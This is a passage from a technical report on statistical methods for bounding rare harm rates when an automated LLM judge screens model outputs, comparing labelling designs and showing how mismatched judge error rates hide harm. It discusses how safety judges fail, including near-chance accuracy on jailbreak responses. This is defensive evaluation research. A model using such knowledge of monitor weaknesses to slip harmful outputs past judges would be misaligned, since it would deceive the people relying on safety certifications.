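High agreement also doesn't prove that a judge is useful. Suppose one output in 1,000 is harmful, and a judge flags one output in 1,000 at random. It agrees with people 99.8% of the time and flags the right share on average, but its verdicts are useless because ρ² is zero. Dorner and colleagues prove that such judges exist at every agreement rate of at least 50% and below 100%.

Dorner and colleagues ran their experiments on general benchmarks, not safety tests. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, the judge could at best make each human label worth less than two labels used alone, except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The maximum was also always below two on MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbot answers. Scores that expressed the judge's confidence did better than yes-or-no verdicts, but still not above two when the evaluated model was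 stronger than the judge. Dorner and colleagues point out that human labelling can be reduced further where judging is much easier than the task. This may be the case for some kinds of harm, but the judge's errors would still have to be rarer than the harm.

### When the control labels are used only for t and f

The outlook is worse with a separate control sample, because uncertainty about f then sets a floor under the uncertainty about θ. Suppose an evaluator has unlimited verdicts and knows that t is exactly 0.9. The only remaining error is in f, which the evaluator estimates from m₀ harmless outputs. Its standard error is √(f(1 − f)/m₀), and the Rogan–Gladen correction divides this by t − f. If f is 2%, the number of harmless outputs that gives a one-sided 95% margin of 0.1 percentage points is

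m₀ = 1.645² × 0.02 × 0.98/(0.001 × 0.88)² ≈ 68,500.

Direct labelling takes far less work. At a harm rate of 0.1%, about 2,700 random human labels give the same margin, and if 3,000 labels turn up no harm, the upper limit is 0.1%. A safer model doesn't reduce the 68,500 figure, because the judge raises false alarms even when no outputs are harmful.

We can make the comparison general. Suppose the n control labels contain harmful and harmless outputs in the same proportions as the evaluated set, and verdicts are unlimited. The variance of the Rogan–Gladen estimate is then

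[θ(1 − θ)/n] × (1/ρ² − 1).

This is lower than the variance from human labels alone only if ρ² is above one half. For the judge with t = 0.9 and f = 0.02, that requires a harm rate above about 2.9%. It follows from Dorner and colleagues' argument that the correction can never lower the variance when half or more of the flags are wrong.

Lee and colleagues derive an equivalent condition. A judge that is equally good at recognising both kinds of output cannot beat human labels, whatever the rate, unless it is right at least 85% of the time. They tested seven judges on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, and none met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark for judges, GPT-4.1-mini met it.

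The certification test in *Noisy but Valid* uses the control labels in the same way. A model whose harm rate is exactly at the required standard, α, would have a flagged share of

p_α = f + (t − f)α.

The evaluator estimates t and f from the control sample, calculates p_α, and lowers it to allow for chance:

threshold = p_α − 1.645 × √[p_α(1 − p_α)/N + α²t(1 − t)/m₁ + (1 − α)²f(1 − f)/m₀].

Here m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless outputs in the control sample. The three terms under the root come from the verdicts, the estimate of t and the estimate of f. The model passes if the share of the judge-only sample that the judge flags is below the threshold.

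With the example's counts, the strictest standard the model would pass is about 3.1% when the test combines the judge with the human labels, and 2.9% when the corresponding test uses the human labels alone. Adding the judge makes the result worse, as expected from the general comparison when ρ² is 0.35.

*Noisy but Valid* states when its test has more power than human labels alone, meaning a better chance of certifying a model that deserves it:

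(t − f)² > [α²t(1 − t)/θ + (1 − α)²f(1 − f)/(1 − θ)]/[θ(1 − θ)].

If the harm rate is close to the standard, this reduces to ρ² > 1/2. For a fixed standard, the safer the model is, the better the judge must be. The derivation replaces α with θ in one part of the human-only test, so the condition is approximate when α and θ are far apart.

The paper describes its control of false certifications as a finite-sample guarantee, but its theorem includes an approximation term, bounding the chance of certifying an unsafe model by 5% plus an unspecified multiple of 1/√N + 1/√m₁ + 1/√m₀. With 25 harmful outputs in the control sample, 1/√m₁ alone is 0.2, four times the 5%. At a harm rate of 0.1%, 1,000 randomly chosen labelled outputs include so few harmful ones that the bound may be uninformative. If they include none, the evaluator can't calculate the threshold, because t can't be estimated. *Noisy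 but Valid* acknowledges that the approximation may be poor for rare failures and suggests using exact binomial limits instead.

Its main simulation is far from that situation, with a failure threshold of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 verdicts. The test controlled false certifications, and it beat human labels alone when the judge was good. In a variation with t fixed at 0.95, it was clearly better than human labels alone at a false-positive rate of 5% and no better at 50%. The paper found similar patterns in two collections of online comments, where a failure meant that a small language model had misclassified a comment, and in SafeRLHF, a dataset of chatbot responses with human safety labels. At a harm rate of 0.1%, an evaluator would need about 25,000 labels to get as many harmful outputs in the control sample as in the main simulation.

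PPI-based tests usually had more power than the test proposed in *Noisy but Valid*. *Noisy but Valid* defends the loss of power on the grounds that knowing t and f helps an evaluator choose a judge. But an evaluator with a random subset does not have to give up power to learn these error rates, because the joint fit also estimates both, and Chen and colleagues proved that it is as precise in large samples as the best-tuned PPI++.

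### What knowing the error rates would add

None of the practical methods in *Noisy but Valid* matched a test that was given the judge's true error rates. When t and f are known, the chance of failing to certify a safe model falls to zero as the judge gives more verdicts, but when they are estimated, it levels off at a value that depends on the control sample. The paper calls this difference the "Oracle Gap".

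Shen and colleagues give a formula that shows its size. If t and f are known, the variance of the joint fit is

[θ(1 − θ)/n]/[1 + (N/n)ρ²],

which keeps falling as N grows. Take 1,000 human labels, 20,000 verdicts and a harm rate of 0.1%. Each human label would be worth 1.76 labels if t and f were known, compared with 1.04 when they are not. At a harm rate of 10%, the figures would be 15.5 and 3.2.

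*Noisy but Valid* suggests that better modelling of the judge might narrow the gap. But the limit that Dorner and colleagues proved applies to every unbiased method with the same data, so narrowing the gap requires either outside knowledge of t and f or accepting bias. When harm is rare, wrong outside knowledge can cause a large relative error in the estimate. In the case just described, fixing f at 2.1% when it was really 2.0% would lower the estimated harm rate from 0.10% to about 0.05%, by Shen and colleagues' formula for the bias.

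Shen and colleagues accept some bias by restricting t and f to set ranges, which prevents a few unlucky labels from pulling them to extreme values. In tests on toxic comments and SafeRLHF, their method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that don't divide the outputs into groups. The version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. Since the squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, the largest reductions are equivalent to having about 10% and 43% more labels.

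The experiments don't show that the constrained fit would give valid upper limits. A method can have a low mean squared error, meaning that its estimates are close to the truth on average, while its upper limits fall below the true rate too often. The default ranges are also 75% intervals, so each would miss the true error rate about a quarter of the time. Shen and colleagues use the same labels to set the ranges and to compute the likelihood, which their theory doesn't cover. An evaluator who wanted a limit would need much wider ranges, such as the 99.9% intervals in the simulation method described earlier, which would lose most of the gain.

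### Labelling outputs according to the judge's verdict

So far, the human labels have come from a random subset or from another source. A random subset is inefficient when harm is rare. If the judge flags 2% of outputs, only about 20 of 1,000 random labels go to flagged outputs, even if most harmful outputs are flagged. An evaluator could instead run the judge first and then decide how many flagged and unflagged outputs to label.

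Labelling only flagged outputs, as Schwinn and colleagues did in their audit, gives a lower limit on the harm rate but no useful upper limit, because nobody looks at the unflagged outputs. Suppose the judge flags 2% of outputs, people label 500 of these, and they find 150 harmful. Then a is about 30%, and flagged harmful outputs make up about 0.6% of all outputs. The exact 95% lower limit on a is 26.6%, so the harm rate is at least 0.53%. The harm rate would be 0.67% if the judge flagged 90% of the harmful outputs, but about 3.5% if it flagged 17%, as one of the judges in Gao's test did.

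Now suppose people also label 1,000 unflagged outputs and find none harmful. We can set exact upper limits on a and c and put them into θ = pa + (1 − p)c. Splitting the 5% error probability equally gives each limit 2.5%:

- For 150 harmful outputs among 500 flagged ones, a is at most 34.2%, which contributes 0.02 × 34.2%, or 0.685%.
- For none among 1,000 unflagged ones, c is at most 0.368%, which contributes 0.98 × 0.368%, or 0.361%.

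The upper limit on the harm rate is the sum, about 1.05%. About a third of it comes from harm that the judge may have missed, although labellers found no such harm. (We have treated the 2% as exact, which is reasonable if the judge has read all the outputs in question. If they are a sample from a larger population, p needs an upper limit too.)

More labels on flagged outputs would help only a little. Even if the evaluator knew that a was exactly 30%, the limit would be 0.89%. Reducing the contribution from missed harm to 0.1 percentage points would require labelling about 3,600 unflagged outputs and finding none harmful. It takes this many because the rule of three still applies to the unflagged outputs, which are nearly all of the outputs.

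The likelihood for this design is a small change to the one for a random subset:

ln L = [k ln p + (N − k) ln(1 − p)] + [n₁₁ ln a + n₀₁ ln(1 − a)] + [n₁₀ ln c + n₀₀ ln(1 − c)].

The labelled outputs no longer appear in the first bracket because the evaluator chose how many of them were flagged, so they carry no information about p. For the same reason, the evaluator cannot estimate t and f directly from these labels. In the example, 350 of the 1,350 harmless labelled outputs were flagged, which would suggest a false-positive rate of 26%. The real rate is about 1.4%, because the judge flagged 2% of outputs and 70% of those were false alarms.

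### How to divide the labels between flagged and unflagged outputs

A rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934 gives the division with the smallest variance. The number of labels in each group should be proportional to the group's share of all outputs times the standard deviation of a single label in it. For the flagged group this is p√(a(1 − a)), and for the unflagged group it is (1 − p)√(c(1 − c)). If the judge has read so many outputs that p is known, the variance of the estimated harm rate becomes

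[θ(1 − θ)/n] × [√(tf) + √((1 − t)(1 − f))]².

The second factor doesn't contain θ, so the relative gain is the same at every harm rate. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.02, the factor is 0.2, which makes each label worth five random ones. When the labelled outputs were a random subset and the harm rate was 0.1%, the same judge made each label worth 1.04. At any harm rate, the best division for this judge puts 30% of the labels on flagged outputs.

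However, reducing the variance fivefold doesn't reduce the upper limit by as much. In the example with 1,500 labels, the standard error from the flagged outputs is 0.04 percentage points, compared with 0.20 for 1,500 random labels at the same estimated harm rate. Yet 1,500 random labels with 9 harmful outputs would give an exact limit of 1.04%, almost the same as the 1.05% above. The variance formula describes samples with many harmful outputs that the judge missed, and the sample in this example has none.

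An evaluator can avoid the cost of searching the unflagged outputs by measuring t elsewhere. Harm that the judge caught makes up tθ of all outputs, which is also pa, so

θ = pa/t.

The upper limit no longer depends on the false-positive rate, because people have checked the judge's flags. Suppose the judge flags 90 of 100 harmful outputs from a separate collection, which gives an exact lower limit on t of 82.4% with a 2.5% error probability. With pa at most 0.685% as before, the upper limit on the harm rate is 0.83% instead of 1.05%, and the evaluator needs 600 labels instead of 1,500.

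The judge saves more human labels when harm is rarer. At a harm rate of 0.1% with t = 0.9 and f = 0.02, about 43 of 1,000 flagged outputs would be harmful. Together with the same 100 outputs used to estimate t, this gives a limit of about 0.15%. A random sample of 3,000 human labels would contain about 3 harmful outputs and give a limit of 0.26%. The saving depends entirely on the assumption that the judge catches harm in the evaluated outputs at least as often as in the separate collection, which the evaluator uses in place of direct evidence about missed harm.

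### Dividing a separate control sample

An evaluator who has to estimate both t and f from a separate control sample must decide how many harmful and harmless outputs it should contain. Lee and colleagues point out that equal numbers are usually wasteful and propose a rule. In the notation used here, it is

m₀/m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √[f/(1 − t)].

It comes from minimising the part of the variance that depends on the control sample, (1 − θ)²f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ²t(1 − t)/m₁, with the total number of labels fixed. The exact solution is

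m₀/m₁ = (1 − θ)√(f(1 − f))/[θ√(t(1 − t))].

Lee and colleagues simplify this by assuming the judge is nearly perfect, so that t and 1 − f are close to 1 and the flagged share p is close to θ. Their procedure first labels a small pilot sample, for example ten outputs of each kind, to get rough values of t and f, and then uses the rule to split the remaining labels. In simulations with 200 control labels, this procedure gave shorter intervals than an equal split.

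When harm is rare, the flagged share is far from the harm rate even for a good judge. At a harm rate of 0.1% with t = 0.9 and f = 0.02, the simplified rule gives 21 harmless outputs for each harmful one, while the exact solution gives 466. The simplified rule still raises the variance only about 4% above the minimum, whereas an equal split between harmless and harmful outputs would double the minimum.

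For an upper limit, the simplified rule is probably better. With 1,000 labels, the exact solution leaves two harmful outputs for estimating t. If the judge flagged both, the exact 95% lower limit on t would be 22%, so the harm rate could be more than four times what it would be if t were 100%. The simplified rule leaves about 45 harmful outputs, and if the judge flagged 41 of them, the lower limit would be about 80%. The variance formula doesn't account for this difference because it assumes that the errors in t are small.

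### Comparing designs before paying for labels

An evaluator can compare these designs in advance by choosing plausible values of θ, t and f and computing the profile limit on an Asimov data set for each design.

The table does this for a budget of 2,000 human labels and 100,000 verdicts, with θ = 1%, t = 0.9 and f = 0.02.

| Outputs that people label | Standard error | Expected limit |
|---|---|---|
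| 2,000 at random, no judge | 0.22 points | 1.41% |
| 2,000 at random, joint fit | 0.19 points | 1.33% |
| Separate sample: 124 harmful, 1,876 harmless | 0.37 points | 1.55% |
| 600 flagged, 1,400 unflagged | 0.10 points | 1.22% |
| 1,600 flagged, 400 harmful from elsewhere | 0.04 points | 1.08% |

The third row uses Lee and colleagues' rule, which gives a worse limit than having no judge. Using the judge's verdicts to choose which outputs humans label improves the limit more than adding 100,000 verdicts to a random sample does.

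The fourth row is somewhat optimistic. Labellers would find only 1.4 harmful outputs on average among the 1,400 unflagged ones, and with so few, the threshold of 2.71 gives limits that are too low. If they found one, the guaranteed method would give a limit of 1.40%, compared with an exact limit of 1.45% for 20 harmful outputs among 2,000 random labels. The last row does not have this small-count problem, but it relies on t being the same in both places, and collecting 400 harmful outputs may be expensive.

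The calculation also depends on guesses, so an evaluator should repeat it for a worse judge. If t were 0.6 instead of 0.9, the standard error in the fourth row would rise from 0.10 to 0.17 percentage points. Labellers would see the extra misses, because they could expect to find about six harmful outputs among the unflagged ones instead of one or two. In the last row, they would see the extra misses only if the judge also missed more of the 400 harmful outputs from elsewhere.

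## When the judge errs differently on the outputs being evaluated

The cheapest design in the last comparison measured the judge's true-positive rate, t, on harmful outputs collected elsewhere. Any analysis with a separate control sample similarly uses error rates measured on one set of outputs to correct the judge's verdicts on another.

This works only if, once we know whether an output is harmful, knowing which sample it came from doesn't change the probability that the judge flags it:

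P(flag | harmful, control sample) = P(flag | harmful, judge-only sample)

P(flag | harmless, control sample) = P(flag | harmless, judge-only sample).

The first line means that t is the same in both samples, and the second means that the false-positive rate, f, is too. Lee and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that evaluators normally use the same judge and prompt on both samples. They acknowledge that it can still fail if the judge reacts to an output's length or style, or to the type of prompt. The word "harmful" must also mean the same thing in both samples. If one team of labellers counts useless instructions as harmful and another doesn't, the two teams are measuring different error rates.

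The assumption can fail even if the judge treats each kind of output consistently, because t and f are averages over different kinds of output. Suppose a judge flags 1% of short harmless outputs and 6% of long ones. Then f is 3% in a control sample where 40% of the harmless outputs are long, but 2% in a judge-only sample where 20% are long.

### When only the harm rate changes

A control sample often has a different harm rate from the outputs under evaluation. Labellers may have added harmful outputs to measure t, or the sample may come from an older model. If t and f stay the same, the Rogan–Gladen correction still works, because it uses only t and f from the control sample. PPI does not work, because it uses the judge's average error on the control sample, which depends on the harm rate.

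The table shows each method's large-sample result for a judge with t = 0.9 and f = 2% when the true harm rate is 1%.

| Method | Control sample 20% harmful | Control sample 0.1% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| PPI | 3.3% | 0.89% |
| Tuned PPI++, or the joint fit for a random subset | 5.1% | 0.13% |

The methods in the last row were the most precise when the control sample was a random subset. Here they do worst, because they use the harm rate in the control sample as direct evidence about the harm rate in the judge-only sample. With a control sample from a safer model, they would miss almost nine tenths of the harm. The likelihood for a separate control sample avoids this error because its control terms do not include θ.

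Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. They held the true share of correct answers at 50% in the evaluated set and varied it from 25% to 75% in the control sample, without changing the judge's error rates. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased, but PPI was biased whenever the two shares differed.

In practice, the harm rate rarely changes alone. Someone who adds harmful outputs to a control sample may pick blatant ones, which are easy to recognise, and so measure a t that is too high for the subtler harm in the evaluated set. If t or f changes, Rogan–Gladen and PPI both fail.

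A random control subset avoids the problem because every evaluated output has the same chance of being labelled. The subset can differ from the rest only by chance, which the likelihood already allows for. A reused benchmark can differ in other ways, since it contains other models' responses to other prompts. If the developer updates the model, a random subset of the old model's outputs becomes a separate control sample and may also differ by more than chance.

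### How a wrong error rate hides harm

Let the control sample give f = 3% when the true value on the evaluated outputs is 2%, as in the example of short and long outputs. Let t be 0.9 in both samples and the true harm rate 1%. The judge then flags

p = 2% + (0.9 − 0.02) × 1% = 2.88%

of the outputs. The evaluator, who believes that false alarms alone should produce 3%, calculates

θ̂ = (2.88% − 3%)/(0.9 − 0.03) ≈ −0.14%.

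The estimate no longer shows any harm. In general, if the true false-positive rate is f′ and the evaluator uses f, the estimate is off by (f′ − f)(1 − θ)/(t − f). This error doesn't depend on the sample size, so more data make the wrong estimate look more certain. The next table gives the 95% upper limits from the profile likelihood when θ is constrained to be at least zero, t is known, and the observed shares are exactly 3% and 2.88%.

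| Harmless outputs in the control sample | Limit with 20,000 verdicts | Limit with 1,000,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82% | 0.79% |
| 10,000 | 0.27% | 0.20% |
| 100,000 | 0.15% | 0.035% |

All of these limits are below the true rate of 1%. Extra human labels do more damage than extra verdicts, because they come from the wrong population and make the evaluator more confident in the wrong f. Only the result in the last cell gives the evaluator much reason to suspect a problem. With that much data, a flagged share so far below 3% would occur by chance less than 2% of the time, even if the model never produced a harmful output.

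An error in the other direction is safer, but it might leave a developer unable to certify a model that deserves it. If the control sample gave 2% and the true rate were 3%, the estimate would be 2.1%.

If the judge's true-positive rate, t, is lower on the evaluated outputs than in the control sample, the estimated harm rate will be too low. If the true harm rate is 1% and the false-positive rate, f, is 2% in both samples, but t drops from 0.9 in the control sample to 0.6 on the evaluated outputs, the judge flags 2.58% of outputs. The corrected harm rate is then (2.58% − 2%)/0.88, or 0.66%. In general, the estimate is the true rate multiplied by (t′ − f)/(t − f), where t′ is the true-positive rate on the evaluated outputs. At t′ = 0.3 it would be 0.32%. It takes a large fall in t to bias the estimate as much as a one-point error in f, but the result is always a plausible positive number,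 so the error is hard to notice. The design that has people check the judge's flags and takes t from elsewhere isn't affected by errors in f, but the same fall in t would make its estimate a third too low.

### How much error rates change between models

Fiedler tested the same judges on two models' answers to the same questions. On biology questions, one judge's t − f was 0.18 for the answers of Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 for those of Qwen 2.5 7B. A second judge's values were 0.09 and 0.38. The differences between the two models' answers were much smaller on mathematics questions, where the first judge's values were 0.64 and 0.67.

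In one of these comparisons, Fiedler applied the same error rates to both models, and the corrected difference in accuracy was negative with high confidence, although the true difference was positive. In simulations where t − f was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction produced more bias and lower coverage than the uncorrected verdicts.

These judges marked answers as right or wrong, whereas *A Coin Flip for Safety*, by Schwinn and colleagues, tested judges of harmful outputs against human labels. They drew 100 harmful requests ("behaviours") at random from HarmBench's test set of 400 and put them to four openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They made the requests both directly and through four kinds of automated attack, some of which make many attempts or use a judge's scores to guide the search. A fifth judge, StrongREJECT, screened all the responses,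 and people labelled only responses it had flagged.

That produced 6,642 labels. Schwinn and colleagues supplied 2,370, and hired labellers who had passed a ten-question test supplied the other 4,272. The labellers used a five-point scale on which partial compliance or worse counted as harmful, even if the instructions wouldn't have worked. A manual review of 90 hired labellers' assignments agreed with 95% of their decisions. By the paper's counts, 1,437 responses (22%) were harmful and 5,205 (78%) were harmless, although its text swaps the two percentages. StrongREJECT's precision on this collection was therefore about 22%.

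Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the labelled responses, chosen so that half of those for each combination of model and attack were harmful. With that balance, guessing gives 50% accuracy, and t − f equals twice the accuracy minus one. On responses to direct requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% for Llama 3.1 8B to 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, so t − f ranged from −0.10 to 0.16. The Rogan–Gladen correction requires a positive t − f, so it could not be used for Llama 3.1 8B.

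Accuracy also varied with the attack and the topic, and outputs from smaller models were slightly harder to judge than those from larger ones. The effect of an attack depended on the model: direct requests were among the hardest cases to judge when Llama 3.1 8B was responding, but considerably easier when Gemma was. An evaluator therefore can't simply add separately measured corrections for the attack and the model. Some requests were much harder to judge than others, and keeping only the 41 with the most reliable verdicts raised average accuracy from below 60% to 70%. Moving a judge's threshold didn't help. JailJudge, for example, gave a random harmful response from Llama a higher score than a random harmless one only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

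### What near-chance accuracy does and doesn't mean

The "coin flip" in the title is not the judges' error rate over all outputs. Most attempts end in an obvious refusal, which almost any judge would classify correctly, and StrongREJECT's screening removed those. Suppose StrongREJECT flags 5% of a model's harmless outputs. If a second judge flags half of those and 0.5% of the rest, its overall false-positive rate is

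0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 0.5% ≈ 3%.

A judge can therefore be useless on the hard cases and still have a fairly low f. The audit also does not measure t over all harmful outputs, because it leaves out the ones StrongREJECT missed.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) shows how strongly the choice of cases affects such results. The study used an automatic scorer to find unsupported claims in six models' answers to questions about nonexistent films, cities and scientists. The scorer's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) was 0.67 on 550 responses chosen to include many difficult ones and 0.92 on a balanced sample of 288.

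The comparisons between models in the Schwinn audit are more informative than the absolute accuracies, because all the responses passed the same screen. The comparisons still need some care, since the screen may have let through different kinds of response from different models. They are good evidence that a judge's errors change with the model and attack, but an evaluator can't use them to estimate how much f would change over all outputs.

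Error rates also depend on what is counted. Researchers often call an attack successful if the judge flags any one of many attempts, so an f measured on single outputs is the wrong error rate for a count of successful attacks. If every attempt is harmless, the attempts are independent and f is 0.1%, the chance of at least one flag is about 10% after 100 attempts and over 99.99% after 10,000.

Asking several judges does not reliably detect such changes without human labels, because the judges can make the same mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues measured each judge's accuracy on the responses that all the other judges got wrong. For three of the four judges, accuracy was between 17% and 30% on these responses, compared with between 51% and 59% overall. Part of the drop may come from a shared tendency to flag too much, rather than shared trouble with particular responses, but a majority vote would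 fail either way. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

### Measuring the error rates in bins

Particle physicists using the matrix method have the same problem, because they measure the efficiencies for real and fake leptons in one region and apply them in another. Ducu (2024), in *ATLAS searches for higgsinos with R-parity violating couplings in events with leptons*, states the assumption that the fake efficiency is the same in both regions. In that analysis, the fake efficiency was up to twice as high in events with two jets from bottom quarks.

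Physicists mainly correct for this by measuring the efficiencies in bins. The ATLAS Collaboration (2022), in *Measurement of the energy asymmetry in tt̄j production at 13 TeV*, found that the share of fake electrons passing the tight criteria ranged from 23% to 59%, depending on the electron's momentum and angle and on when the data were recorded. A single average would have given a wrong estimate wherever the mix of electrons differed from that in the control region.

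The equivalent for a judge is to divide the outputs into strata, as Shen and colleagues do in their constrained fits. In the example of short and long outputs, the evaluator measures f = 1% for short ones and 6% for long ones. If the harm rate is 1% in both groups, the judge flags 1.89% of the short outputs and 6.84% of the long ones, and correcting each group separately gives

(1.89% − 1%)/0.89 = 1% and (6.84% − 6%)/0.84 = 1%.

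The weighted average is also 1%, whereas the single correction gave −0.14%. This works because the evaluator can see the length of every output, labelled or not. Lee and colleagues suggest the same division by length.

Choosing the right variable to stratify by is harder. *Tools for estimating fake/non-prompt lepton backgrounds with the ATLAS detector* gives an example with muons from decays inside jets. When physicists grouped the muons by momentum, the share that looked isolated still depended strongly on how energetic the rest of the event was. The dependence was much weaker when they grouped the muons by the sum of muon momentum and nearby energy, which approximates the parent jet's momentum. A judge's strata should similarly be based on the features of outputs that lead to its errors. If a judge tends to flag responses that describe a danger before refusing to help, dividing the outputs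 by topic may leave f varying within every stratum.

Each stratum also needs enough labels of its own. Crayton measured the automatic scorer separately under six follow-up prompts, some neutral and some pressing the model to accept a false claim. The false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% (1 of 38 responses) to 33.3% (7 of 21), but a statistical test could not reject the hypothesis that all six rates were equal. The reference labels also came from another language model rather than from people.

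Crayton then tried to correct a comparison between two of the prompts, using the scorer's separate error rate for each. The difference was 11.3 percentage points according to the scorer and 7.0 according to the reference labels. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, with a 95% interval from −14.6 to 19.7, which Crayton judged too uncertain to use. This uncertainty would be a bigger problem for rare harm, because an f of 2% has to be known to within a small fraction of a point.

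### Transfer factors

Physicists often express the correction as a transfer factor. One version, the fake factor, is ε_f/(1 − ε_f), where ε_f is the fake efficiency. Multiplying it by the number of fake leptons in the loose sample predicts the number in the tight sample. For a judge, the factor is f/(1 − f), and multiplying it by the number of harmless unflagged outputs predicts the number of false alarms.

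When harm is rare, almost all unflagged outputs are harmless. In the running example, 97.12% of outputs are unflagged, so the fake factor of 0.03/0.97 predicts false alarms on 3.0% of outputs. The judge flagged only 2.88% in total, so the correction again leaves no estimated harm. The fake factor is the same correction written differently, and it fails when the false-alarm rate f is wrong.

A correction that physicists use when measuring real leptons is more promising. They simulate the efficiency in the environment they care about and multiply it by a scale factor, which is the ratio of real to simulated efficiency in an environment where measurement is easier. They do this because the ratio changes less between environments than the efficiency does.

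An evaluator could compare how often the judge flags each model's responses to innocent prompts, since nearly all of those responses are harmless. If the judge flags 1.5% of the old model's responses and 1.0% of the new model's, the ratio is 2/3. Multiplying the old f of 3% by 2/3 gives 2%, which is correct in this example. But the evaluator is now assuming that the ratio is the same for innocent and harmful requests, instead of assuming that f is the same for both models. The new assumption may well be false if most false alarms come from partial refusals, since innocent prompts produce few of them. The ratio may be more useful as a warning that f has changed than as a correction.

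### Closure tests and spot checks

Physicists check whether an efficiency transfers with a closure test, in which they use the method to predict something they can verify, usually the counts in a validation region. In the energy-asymmetry measurement, ATLAS physicists measured fake efficiencies in events with little missing momentum and compared them with those in events with more. The differences were well within the uncertainty they had already assigned to this background.

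*Tools for estimating fake/non-prompt lepton backgrounds with the ATLAS detector* describes a validation region where the prediction was generally good but too high for events in which the two most energetic leptons were close together. Each lepton made the other look less isolated, so real leptons failed the tight criteria and the method counted them as fakes. This corresponds to a fall in t on one kind of output. The prediction also disagreed with the data for very energetic leptons, perhaps because the control region had too few events for more than one bin above 50 GeV. The collaboration didn't investigate this discrepancy thoroughly, since it affected only a small part of the analysis. An evaluator looking for rare harm can't dismiss a small group of outputs so easily, because it may contain all the harm.

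The most direct closure test for a judge is a spot check, in which people label a random sample of the evaluated model's own outputs, but it can require many labels. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 1,600 harmless outputs to have an 80% chance of detecting that f is 2% instead of 3%, even if the 3% is known exactly. A smaller spot check will often pass when the error rates have changed. Fiedler likewise warns that the interval for the difference in t − f must include zero for error rates to be shared, but that this isn't enough to justify sharing them. On the mathematics questions, the closest match between the two models still had an interval from −0.14 to 0.08.

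A spot check of that size also measures the harm rate. At a harm rate of 1%, 1,600 random labels would include about 16 harmful outputs, and those labels alone would give an exact upper limit of 1.5%. The evaluator would then have a random control subset and may not need the old sample.

If the evaluator uses both old and new labels, the fit needs separate rates for the two samples, or a parameter for the difference between them, so that the old labels don't outweigh the new ones. Suppose 10,000 old harmless outputs give an f of 3% and 500 new ones give 2%. A fit with one shared f would put it at 2.95%, even though only the new labels come from the evaluated model.

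### An allowance for the remaining mismatch

Physicists add a nuisance parameter for whatever mismatch may remain. For a judge, we can write the false-positive rate on the evaluated outputs as f + δ, where f is the rate in the control sample, and add to the log-likelihood the Gaussian constraint term

−δ²/(2s²).

The standard deviation s represents how large a mismatch the evaluator considers plausible. A higher rate of harmful outputs can now fit the data if the judge raises fewer false alarms on the evaluated outputs than on the labelled sample.

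The table applies this to the earlier example, with the control sample treated as separate. In that example, the judge flagged 900 of 20,000 judge-only outputs, 18 of 20 harmful control outputs and 27 of 980 harmless control outputs.

| Allowance for a mismatch in f | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| s = 0.5 points | 3.4% |
| s = 1 point | 4.1% |
| No information about f | 6.0% |

An allowance of one percentage point raises the limit by about 1.1 points. (If the evaluator instead lets f take any value within one point of its control value without penalty, the limit is 4.2%.) In the example where the control sample gave 3% and the true value was 2%, with 10,000 harmless control outputs and 20,000 verdicts, the same allowance raises the limit from 0.27% to about 1.8%, which is above the true rate of 1%.

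The problem is much worse when a developer wants to show that harm is very rare. Even with unlimited verdicts and labels, the upper limit stays at least about 1.645s/(t − f) above the estimate. With t = 0.9, f = 2% and an estimated harm rate of zero, a limit of 0.1% requires s to be about 0.05 percentage points or less. The developer would therefore need to know that f is the same in both samples to within about a fortieth of its value.

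Physicists' allowances are much larger than that. In one of the ATLAS analyses, differences between regions in simulated events led to allowances of 10% to 20% of the fake efficiency, and 40% for energetic muons. Ducu reports 30% for most leptons and 50% for energetic electrons, to cover differences in the jets and the type of event. With an f of 2%, allowances of 10%, 30% and 50% would mean the upper limit could not fall below about 0.4%, 1.1% and 1.9% respectively.

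Physicists can accept such large uncertainties when fakes are a small part of their sample. In the energy-asymmetry measurement, the estimated number of events with fake leptons was 580 ± 300, out of about 30,000 expected in total, so an error of about half the fakes had little effect. At a harm rate of 0.1%, almost all of a judge's flags are false alarms, and the same relative error in their number would be many times larger than the number of harmful outputs.

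The evaluator also has to justify s, and the obvious evidence is how much f has varied across several earlier models whose outputs people have labelled. If f was 1.8%, 2.1% and 2.6% for three models, an s of 0.05 points would be too small to defend. But three models give only a rough estimate of the spread, and a fourth could fall outside their range. An s chosen by judgement still gives a more realistic limit than setting s to zero, though the 95% confidence level then depends on that judgement. The same method works for t, and evaluators who take t from elsewhere and have people check the flags should use it.

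### Outputs for which there are no labels

None of these repairs works for a kind of output that nobody has labelled. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) studies whether a correction to a judge's confidence scores carries over from one task to another, and notes that several earlier studies of those scores had not tested this. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) warns that its method of calibrating a judge group by group may not protect groups missing from the calibration data.

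Suppose 1% of the evaluated outputs are in a language that doesn't appear in the control sample, and the judge flags 2% of them. If t and f in this stratum are both 2%, the judge's verdicts carry no information, and the likelihood is the same for any harm rate from 0 to 100%. Without an assumption about how the judge behaves in that language, the upper limit for the stratum is therefore 100%, which could add one percentage point to the overall limit. Collecting more verdicts wouldn't lower the stratum's limit, because they would only make the estimate of the 2% flag rate more precise.

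A random control subset can also miss a small group, but its upper limit is still valid. If a group makes up 0.1% of outputs, 1,000 randomly chosen outputs have a 37% chance of including none of it. If all 1,000 are labelled harmless, the upper limit is 0.3%, which covers the group even if every output in it is harmful. A separate control sample, however, can miss a group of any size. An evaluator who finds such a group has to label some of its outputs, count the whole group as harmful, or leave it out of the safety claim.

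## When the labels are not independent of one another

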